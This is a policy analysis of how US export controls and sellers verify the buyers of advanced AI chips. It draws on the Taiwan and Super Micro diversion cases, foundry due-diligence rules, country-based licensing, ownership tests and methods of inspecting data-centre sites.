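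On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's general manager completed the end-user statement. He named his company as the end user, Taiwan as the country of installation, and a rented room at Chief Telecom, a data centre company, as the site. He also declared that the company would not export the servers to parties under US sanctions, and acknowledged that US export rules applied.

The inspection took place two days later. Several of the people charged attended it with colleagues who did not know about the plan. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease, and that the defendants concealed that the room could not support 130 servers. The room lacked enough electricity and bandwidth according to Focus Taiwan, or enough space according to Bloomberg. An NVIDIA manager then allegedly told his company that the verification was complete.

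Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers, in deliveries of two, 64 and 64. The first two deliveries had left Taiwan by 12 February 2026: 16 servers went straight to China and 50 went through Indonesia. Eight from the third delivery travelled through Japan and Hong Kong. When the exporter tried to send the last 56 to Japan, customs officials noticed irregularities and demanded an export permit. He allegedly pasted together pages from Super Micro's website to support the application, but the case came to light before officials granted the permit. In all, 74 servers reached Chinese buyers. The New York Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026) valued them at nearly $40 million.

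The court has not ruled on these charges. NVIDIA told Bloomberg that its own investigation found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged diversion. At a pre-trial hearing in November, the Chief Telecom manager denied wrongdoing. He compared his company's role to a landlord's and said that customers in the industry often move their servers, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* (2026).

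If the prosecutors are right, the certificate, the data-centre papers and the inspection were not independent checks, because people who knew the statement was false helped prepare or present the evidence for all three. More reviewers would not have helped much, since the four offices that had to approve the order, two each from Super Micro and NVIDIA, all worked from information the defendants had supplied. BIS's suggestion of an independent auditor addresses this weakness better, because an auditor with no stake in the sale could have asked Chief Telecom's head office for the signed lease and the power allocation. BIS's 10-megawatt threshold would probably not have helped, since NVIDIA's own eight-GPU B300 system draws about 14 kilowatts and 130 of them would need less than 2 megawatts.

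Customs officials, by contrast, had evidence that the buyer could not avoid creating, because a buyer who has declared that servers will stay in Taiwan still has to present them for export. But 74 servers had already got through on the routes to Indonesia, Japan and China, so the outcome depended on officials noticing the last shipment.

The gains and risks also differed from person to person. Prosecutors say that the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million from the resales. The general manager who completed the statement is on trial, and prosecutors want a three-year sentence for him. A signature reliably exposes the signer to legal risk, but someone else may collect the money. UDN reports that the two Super Micro managers earned bonuses of more than NT$1 million and NT$2 million on the orders, roughly $30,000 and $65,000. They face up to five years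 in prison, so the scheme made sense for them only if they thought discovery very unlikely.

### Declared use and the US chip tariff

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 per cent duty on some advanced chips, and whether an importer pays depends on the use it declares. The president imposed the duty in Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), in the Federal Register. It covers chips, and products containing them, in two narrow bands of performance:

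- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The H200 falls in the first band. Newer chips such as Rubin are far above both.

The duty does not apply to chips for data centres, repairs, research or start-ups in the United States. Chips for consumer products, civil industry and the public sector are also exempt, and the Commerce Secretary can add other exemptions. A data centre counts only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, so an importer supplying a smaller one has to find another exemption. "Startup" means an emerging growth company under US securities law, which broadly covers companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion.

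The importer claims the exemption when the goods enter the country, by filing them under the tariff heading for the exempt use. The filing instructions from US Customs and Border Protection, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), list a heading for each use but no certificate or other proof. *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (2026), by the customs broker Joffroy, gives the example of a $100,000 shipment on which the duty is either $25,000 or nothing, for identical goods from the same supplier. The importer may not be the user. A server maker importing chips for a customer's data centre has to rely on that customer's account of the site.

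Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary decides, in consultation with the customs and trade authorities, whether end-use certifications are necessary. Neither the proclamation nor the filing instructions explain what happens if the use changes, for example when a US data centre sells its H200s abroad a year later. The law firm White & Case notes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) that the instructions do not specify how importers should support their claims. For some other duties that depend on use, such as those on farm machinery, customs requires documents showing the actual use, and the importer has three years from entry to file them. An importer that claims a chip exemption would be prudent to keep similar records.

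White & Case thinks the duty is aimed mainly at chips on their way to China. These chips are made outside the United States and must pass through it for a laboratory test that BIS requires. Customs normally refunds much of the duty on re-exported goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds here. An importer planning such a sale could avoid the 25 per cent duty by declaring that the chips were for a US data centre. It would then have to tell BIS, in its licence application, that the same chips were going to China. The government could catch this lie by comparing the two statements, if customs and BIS share their records.

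Self-certification suits the tariff better than it suits export control. Importers that declare a taxable use owe duty, so customs can believe them and spend its audits on those claiming exemptions, as the lender does in Townsend's model. The government can also recover the duty lost to a false claim and add a penalty. Suppose an importer avoids $25 million in duty and, if caught, has to repay it and pay a further $50 million. Lying is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. This assumes that the importer is still in business and able to pay.

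### The case for asking anyway

A customer might complete and sign a form in an hour, while a site visit takes an engineer several days and may involve a flight. In the example of 1,000 buyers, 980 are genuine, and a seller that relies on forms can serve them without delay. A form can also stop some customers from breaking the rules out of ignorance. BIS advises sellers to tell customers, before doing business with them, that sales to certain countries need a licence. A buyer that reads and signs this may decide against a resale that it had thought was legal.

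A signed statement also makes it harder for the signer to plead ignorance later. Flying Tiger's general manager had acknowledged in writing that US export rules applied to the servers. In the Super Micro case, the US Justice Department relies on records that allegedly named a pass-through company as the end user.

The false statement may even be the only offence local prosecutors can charge. Bloomberg reports that Taiwan has not yet aligned its export controls with the American ones, and the prosecutors in Keelung charged forgery and breach of trust instead. In Singapore, prosecutors charged two men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly telling Super Micro that servers would go only to the authorised end user. According to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Trois hommes inculpés dans une affaire de serveurs contenant des puces Nvidia* (2025), the authorities had not said whether the servers breached US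 export controls. In either place, a buyer that had made no promises would have been harder to prosecute.

Sellers may stop checking once they have a customer's signed form. Daniel Newman, who runs the analysis firm Futurum Group, told The New York Times that NVIDIA was making its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should say exactly what they want. The newspaper also found that only about three dozen of NVIDIA's 42,000 employees work on its export compliance team. A company that collects thousands of certificates needs people to read them, or it will miss the contradictions that BIS tells sellers to look for.

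Sellers can make a customer's statement worth more by choosing who signs it. If a small Malaysian buyer claims to have a US parent, the seller can ask the parent to sign as well and accept liability for a false statement. The parent has far more assets to lose than the buyer does. The request also tests the claim, since a US company that does not own the buyer has no reason to agree.

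## Checks before delivery at foundries and in export licensing

A supplier can rely less on the customer's signature if it tests a fact the customer does not control or waits for officials to vet the customer. US export rules use both methods before delivery. They place a withholding duty on the supplier, which must hold back goods, access or money until someone has shown that the customer's declared status is true.

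### How a TSMC die reached Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, is on the Entity List, and since 2020 US rules have largely barred foundries from using American technology to make chips for it. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that produces most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List.

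TSMC could lawfully make chips for a Chinese designer if the chips stayed below the performance limits and were not for a listed company, so it did not need to uncover a secret Chinese owner in this case. To check both conditions, it depended heavily on what the designer told it.

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule in the same month. It did not mention Huawei's processor when explaining the rule, but it wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". Until then, foundries had mainly relied on a red flag from October 2023, when BIS told them to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A designer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have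 it packaged elsewhere into a more powerful chip. Foundries could not always check by studying the design, because their contracts might forbid it and because performance is hard to judge from a design file.

### Controlled until shown otherwise

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest export category and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" here means made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the chip's surface. Nobody can mislead the foundry about this, because it runs the process itself. A phone processor therefore starts out under the same presumption as an AI accelerator. Under the January 2025 rule, the presumption fell away in any of these cases:

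- The designer is "approved". BIS named 33 such companies at the start, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Tesla, after several US agencies had reviewed their compliance records and ownership. Others can apply.
- The designer is "authorized". It has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in BIS's Country Groups A:1 and A:5, has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS.
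- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- An approved packager attests to the same thing. BIS named 24, including Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC.

Approved and authorized designers still have to supply a datasheet or other attestation that the chip's performance is below the controlled level, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out. The foundry relies on the designer's word only if US officials have vetted the designer or receive regular reports about it. For other designers, it relies on the packager's count instead.

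The count is an approximation that anyone with the die in hand can make:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × area of the die, added up over all dies in the package.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion, so the presumption stands. A foundry that ships bare dies can't know how many will go into each package, but the packager can, without asking the designer.

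The method disadvantages some honest designers. It tends to overstate a chip's transistor count because it uses the process's density, meaning the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, and few designs are that dense throughout. A start-up with a large but slow chip can therefore fail the transistor test even though the chip's performance is well below the controlled level.

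Authorized designers get more scrutiny from the foundry because no committee has vetted them. The foundry completes a form for each one, covering whether the company is genuine, whether its name matches one on a US screening list, whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any concern the foundry can't resolve is a red flag. Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the products and quantities sold. BIS gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they can help verify a much larger number of designers and packagers. The American states that collected diesel tax higher up the supply chain had the same advantage.

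BIS intended the authorized status to be temporary. In April 2026, it moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) attributes the change to designers needing more time to apply and BIS needing more time to process applications. After 31 December, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from its application. One that applies on 31 December would lose it on 29 June 2027 even if BIS had not reached a decision, so a slow review could have the same effect as a refusal.

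### Fewer ways out since November 2026

The presumption seems to have become much weaker within months. It worked together with a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls that BIS issued in the same week. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. After that, a chip that a foundry presumed to be in the strictest category needed a licence only for certain destinations and customers.

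The remote access rule of November 2026 restores the worldwide requirement in a narrower form. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to send a chip in the strictest category anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Designers also can no longer use the transistor-count route if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or any of five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). BIS restricts countries in Group D:1 on national security grounds and those in D:4 on missile-technology grounds. National Law Review advises foundries to screen their customers again for both location and parent.

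Until November, a Singapore company that had designed a chip with 20 billion transistors for industrial cameras could overcome the presumption with its packager's transistor count. Now the company generally has to apply to BIS for approval, because it can't become an authorized designer from Singapore.

Companies outside the allied countries have the strongest complaint. Designers of controlled chips headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis of the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, described concern about harm to Samsung's foundry and to Korean packagers, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in other countries quickly.

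The official reason for the change is that Chinese companies may set up design firms in third countries to obtain advanced chips. BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use foreign production in this way. This explains why officials want more information about these designers, but it doesn't show that the packagers' counts were unreliable, since a packager counts transistors the same way wherever the designer is based. The case for the change is stronger if BIS doubts that a chip below the transistor limit will stay harmless, for example because the buyer could link many of them together, or if it wants to know who owns the designer before production starts.

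### A country as a stand-in for the buyer

Once a chip is finished and classified, the next check before delivery is the export licence. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. Five more countries bring the total to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The requirement depends on the destination and applies whoever the buyer is and whatever they will do with the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

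The destination matters because BIS cannot see whether a buyer will pass chips to a company from a restricted country, but it can see where diversion has happened before. It therefore uses the country as a proxy for the buyer's intentions, much as an insurer may use a postcode as a proxy for a driver's habits.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 buyers are false. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 are in the five countries, including 14 of the false ones. A licence requirement for those countries flags all 200.

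| | Buyers | False | Chance that a buyer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the five countries | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

The country test catches 70 per cent of the false buyers, more than the early check in the earlier example, but it also stops 186 genuine buyers instead of 49. These figures are assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever most buyers in a suspect country are honest. A university in Singapore and a bank in Kuala Lumpur that want servers for their own use have to wait because of what other companies in their countries have done. They can remove the suspicion only by applying for a licence, not by improving their own records.

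Sales to the six false buyers outside the five countries need no licence under the country test. In the Taiwan indictment, the declared place of installation was Taiwan, so even under the new requirement a seller would not need a licence to deliver those 130 servers there unless it knew about the resale. Brokers can also adapt to the list, since one who finds Malaysia difficult may set up a company in a country that BIS does not yet regard as risky.

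A licence requirement is less severe than a ban because officials can examine flagged buyers individually. BIS reviews applications from the five countries case by case, considering US security interests, the effectiveness of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). A Malaysian buyer's chances of approval therefore depend partly on the Malaysian government. But BIS presumes approval for buyers in most D:1 and D:4 countries that are not under an arms embargo, so an application from Singapore can have a less certain outcome than one from a country that BIS has restricted for years.

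BIS also has reason to pick countries instead of companies because it can put pressure on governments. It warns that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. These measures would hurt a government far more than a shell company, and a government can inspect warehouses, prosecute false declarations and tighten customs checks. The threat is therefore useful even if the country test is a poor guide to any single buyer.

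### The exemption for US-owned recipients

No licence is needed for the five countries if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the sale. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month.

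The exemption puts local companies at a disadvantage. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. The remote access rule does not present evidence that every US-owned recipient is safer, but a practical argument for the distinction is that American authorities can more easily investigate and penalise a US parent.

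The monthly reports let BIS check a buyer's claim of a US parent against American company records, but only after shipment. A server that ships on 1 December 2026 need not appear in a report until 4 January 2027, and by then somebody may have moved it. The reports will be more useful for spotting patterns, such as several buyers naming the same parent, than for stopping a single sale based on a false claim. Having an American parent does not exempt a data centre from the separate control on remote access.

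### Approving the buyer in advance

Officials can avoid judging a buyer by its country if they examine the buyer before it orders anything. A version of this now applies to the United Arab Emirates, where BIS eased its export controls in July 2026. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) described the change as opening the way for the Emirati government to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology without a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved organisations, though the data centre controls still apply.

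Under the existing validated end-user programme of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials vet a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship specified goods to it without a separate licence for each order. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres from 2 October 2024 and promised a rigorous review of applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria". The programme suits customers that repeatedly buy large quantities. If an investigation costs $200,000 and a data centre makes 40 purchases over several years, the cost is $5,000 per purchase. Officials can also demand information about owners and security that a customer would never give to a seller.

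The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made advance approval part of a worldwide system for rationing computing power. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it sorted destinations into three groups:

| Destination | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | No limit, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
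| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| All other countries | A default allocation of 790 million TPP per country, which a country could double by making security commitments to the US government |

A country's allocation of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H200s or 5,600 Rubin GPUs. The 27,500 Rubin GPUs planned for the site in Japan would have equaled almost five such allocations, but Japan was one of the allies with no limit.

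Companies could get past these limits by becoming validated end users, and the rule split the data centre programme into two kinds of status. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply to be *universal* validated end users, who could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. A company with a million such chips could have placed at most 70,000 in India. *National* validated end users could have their headquarters anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but their authorisation covered particular locations up to a set scale (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

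BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed approval requirements for ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services. Meeting such a standard makes a data centre harder to steal from but does little to show whether a paying tenant has told the truth.

Objections came from the middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland and the UAE. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the system to the Allied Powers' rationing in the First World War. According to its *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), companies in the middle group were at a significant disadvantage without validation and had to race other importers for their country's quota. A validated company could obtain more than six times its entire country's default allocation. For companies in this group, government approval would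 have mattered more than price or demand. BIS argued that a three-year plan would give companies predictability while reducing the risk from uncontrolled growth in the most advanced models and largest clusters.

BIS never tested the system. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The remote access rule formally removed the country groups and the data centre validation programme in November 2026, while the general validated end-user programme continues. The failure of the AI Diffusion Rule is therefore weak evidence against approving buyers in advance. Much of the opposition concerned the country quotas, and BIS could have kept the vetting without them. Without data centre validation, a genuine operator in Malaysia that buys chips every month may have to apply for licences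 repeatedly, unless BIS grants it one that covers several purchases.

### Ownership and the 50 per cent test

Both licensing and advance approval depend on knowing who the buyer is, and a company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with another name. Traditionally, restrictions on a listed company did not automatically extend to its legally separate subsidiaries, although a listed parent was a red flag. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies combined.

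An exporter applies the test one level at a time, starting at the top of the ownership chain. A company whose restricted ownership reaches 50 per cent takes on its owner's restrictions, and its own holdings then count in full at the next level. In the examples below, L and M are listed companies, A and C are holding companies, and B is the buyer.

| Ownership chain | Is B restricted? | Listed companies' economic share of B |
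|---|---|---|
| L owns 60% of A, and A owns 50% of B | Yes | 30% |
| L owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | No, but L's stake is a red flag | 49% |
| L owns 30% of B, and M owns 25% of B | Yes | 55% |
| L owns 40% of A and 40% of C, and each of them owns 50% of B | No, but L's stakes are red flags | 40% |

In the first row, L has the smallest economic interest in B, but the rule still applies because L controls A and A holds half of B. L could escape the restriction by selling 11 per cent of A to a friendly investor, cutting its stake to 49 per cent. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but owners can also see from it how far they must cut their stakes to avoid the rule. The rule therefore treats smaller stakes as red flags, and an exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't establish the size of its stake must resolve the question or obtain a licence.

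Exporters object mainly to the work of tracing every foreign customer's owners, including those in countries with closed company registers, and they may face penalties if they get it wrong. Errors also build up along a chain of owners. An exporter with a 90 per cent chance of identifying the owners correctly at each level has about a 73 per cent chance of getting three levels right. BIS argued that without the rule, listed companies could keep buying through affiliates, and officials would have to discover and list each new subsidiary one at a time.

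The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year in November 2025, after the United States and China reached a trade truce, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months. BIS gave no reason for the extension and put off considering public comments on the rule until a later rulemaking.

Advanced chips depend less on the Affiliates Rule than other goods do, because the separate test of headquarters and ultimate parent remains in force, whether or not the parent is on any list. The rule's suspension still leaves a gap when the listed owner is from somewhere other than Macau or a Group D:5 country. For example, the German subsidiary of an Indian company on the Entity List passes the headquarters test, and a search of the list will not show the subsidiary's name.

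### Chips for buyers in China

Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, by contrast, the buyer admits that it is in a restricted country, so the concern is who will use the chips there and how many will be sent. The policy covers chips at or below the level of the H200. The exporter has to supply a series of certifications with its licence application, and BIS presumes denial without them. The full text in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions on quantity, users and the chips themselves.

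The quantity conditions protect American customers. The total computing power of a given chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total that US customers have received. If US customers have received 600,000 H200s, for example, up to 300,000 can go to China and Macau. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. It can support much of this evidence with its own sales records.

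The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. It must also certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and that no military or listed user will get remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application without BIS's agreement. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security.

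The laboratory that tests the chips before export must be headquartered in the United States, must not be controlled by a restricted-country company and must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. It chooses its own sample and confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory.

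BIS says it requires testing by independent laboratories because their results are unbiased and credible. Sending the chips through the United States takes exporters time and makes some of the chips subject to the 25 per cent tariff. The tests are reliable, but the seller's description of the chip was probably already the least doubtful part of the application, since NVIDIA publishes its specifications and BIS can buy the same model.

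The Chinese buyer's screening of its own users is much harder to verify. An exporter can collect a well-written policy without learning whether anyone follows it, and the buyer decides which remote users to list. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of "relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but the rule requires an independent laboratory only for the chips and does not require an independent auditor for the KYC procedures. An auditor with no stake in the sale could compare the buyer's customer files with a sample of its accounts, if the Chinese authorities allowed it.

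The policy also treats companies with the same owner differently depending on where they are. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai can apply for case-by-case review. If its Singapore subsidiary applies for the same chips, BIS presumes denial, as it does for any restricted-country company outside China and Macau. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so resales from third countries to China still face a presumption of denial. This steers permitted trade into direct exports from the United States, where BIS can count the chips and have them tested. But the difference in treatment gives a group that wants its computing power outside China more reason to hide the subsidiary's parent.

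## Checks after delivery by inspection and chip location

After delivery, a supplier or government can check whether servers are at the declared site and who runs them. It can visit the site, ask for a video tour, or send the chip a signal and use the reply time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. US officials call their own site visits post-shipment verifications.

### The Super Micro case

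In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to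 China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

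The servers were already gone, so the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro audited one warehouse in August 2025. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that one Super Micro auditor never looked at the machines he was supposed to check. He was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and Sun gave him photographs and videos of the replicas.

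Before the US Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

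Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The allegations against both remain unproven, and a trial is due in 2027.

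Super Micro is not a defendant. Its independent directors investigated and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation*. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. The directors also found no evidence of direct sales to known restricted parties. This is only weak evidence against diversion, because the alleged scheme used Company-1 to avoid direct sales.

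### Why the checks failed

The table sets out what each check depended on, if the prosecutors are right.

| Check | What it depended on | How the defendants allegedly dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on shipments | The compliance team's authority to stop a sale | Two executives got the holds removed |
| Data-centre papers | Genuine leases | False leases |
| Company audits | An auditor who went and looked | A "friendly" auditor, photographs, replicas |
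| Commerce inspection | Boxes, labels, serial numbers and answers to questions | Relabelled replicas and false statements |

Only the hold could have kept the servers out of China, because the other checks took place after delivery. It failed because executives who wanted the sales could get it lifted. A company can reduce this risk by letting only someone outside the sales organisation release a hold. NVIDIA is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report directly to the chief executive. The officer will rank above the sales managers but will still answer to a chief executive who may want the sale.

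The August audit took place about three months after the $510 million wave, so even a perfect audit would have found an empty warehouse. Its main benefit would have been stopping later orders.

The Commerce inspection may not have failed. The Justice Department describes the replicas as an attempt to pass it, and prosecutors brought charges about three months later. The officials may already have been suspicious when they arrived.

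A replica can pass a check that only counts boxes and reads stickers, but not one that requires it to do something, such as start up and run a program. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, testing one is enough. If 100 out of 1,000 are replicas, an inspector who tests 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are replicas, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Random testing is therefore good at detecting wholesale replacement, as alleged here, but much worse at detecting small losses.

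Electricity use would have been another useful clue. At $500,000 each, roughly the American price of a recent eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers. If each draws 14 kilowatts, running them takes 70 megawatts, before cooling. An ordinary warehouse has far less power than that, and a utility bill is harder to fake than a row of boxes. A buyer could reply that the servers were only in storage, but AI chips lose value as newer models come out, so leaving billions of dollars' worth in boxes for months would itself need explaining.

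### How much diversion there is

The value of these checks depends on how many chips are diverted, and criminal cases provide a minimum. Besides the $510 million, a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) lists a case involving $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips. In October 2026, US prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. With the nearly $40 million in the Taiwan indictment, these cases total about $1 billion. The total is about $3 billion if it includes everything Company-1 bought, instead of only the $510 million.

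At $500,000 per eight-chip server, these sums correspond to 2,000 to 6,000 servers, or 16,000 to 48,000 chips. The true number is probably higher because older servers cost less, but it is still likely to be around 1 per cent or less of the more than 6 million AI chips that NVIDIA expected to sell in a single year. This gives some support to NVIDIA's statement of October 2026, reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), that authorities and the media had found only "insignificant" diversion.

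That statement covers only diversion that has been found. If prosecutors have uncovered one diverted chip in ten, the total is 160,000 to 480,000, but nobody knows the true ratio, which could be much higher or lower. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, earlier claimed that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but that claim no longer holds because Sun has admitted his part in diverting servers.

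Culper Research, a short-seller that profits when a company's share price falls, made a far higher estimate based on NVIDIA's revenue. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee website cites its claim that China drove more than 20 per cent of NVIDIA's computing revenue in the 2026 financial year. The figure includes both illegal diversion and business through Southeast Asian intermediaries. Some of that business may have been lawful, such as renting chips to Chinese companies before the remote access rule, so the estimate is better read as a claim about Chinese demand than as a count of smuggled chips.

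### Visits, video and signals

The main ways to check a site differ in cost and in how easily somebody can stage the evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares methods that BIS or exporters could introduce within about a year. The table draws on its comparison.

| Method | What the checker learns | Main weakness | Cost |
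|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Whether working servers are there, and who seems to run them | Needs trained staff, and notice gives the holder time to prepare | High |
| Remote video | What the camera shows | Easier to stage, including with AI-generated video | Medium |
| Signal delay | The greatest possible distance between a chip and a reference server | Shows little while chips are in transit or in storage | Low per check |

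Avellar recommends on-site inspection for high-risk exports, not as a routine measure. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for it for the 2027 financial year would not fully close the gap. Visits are also hard to scale up. If each one takes two officers a week, including travel and the written report, a pair could make about 45 visits a year, so visiting 1,000 sites annually would take roughly 44 officers. Annual visits would also have missed the three-week wave in the Super Micro case while it was happening.

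Surprise matters more than frequency in inspections. A chip holder that knows the date can borrow servers or set up replicas, but without notice it would have to keep them in place all year. Unannounced inspections may not detect a theft any sooner on average, but they are more likely to show the site in its normal state. They are difficult to arrange abroad because officials may need the host government's consent and the company's cooperation to enter.

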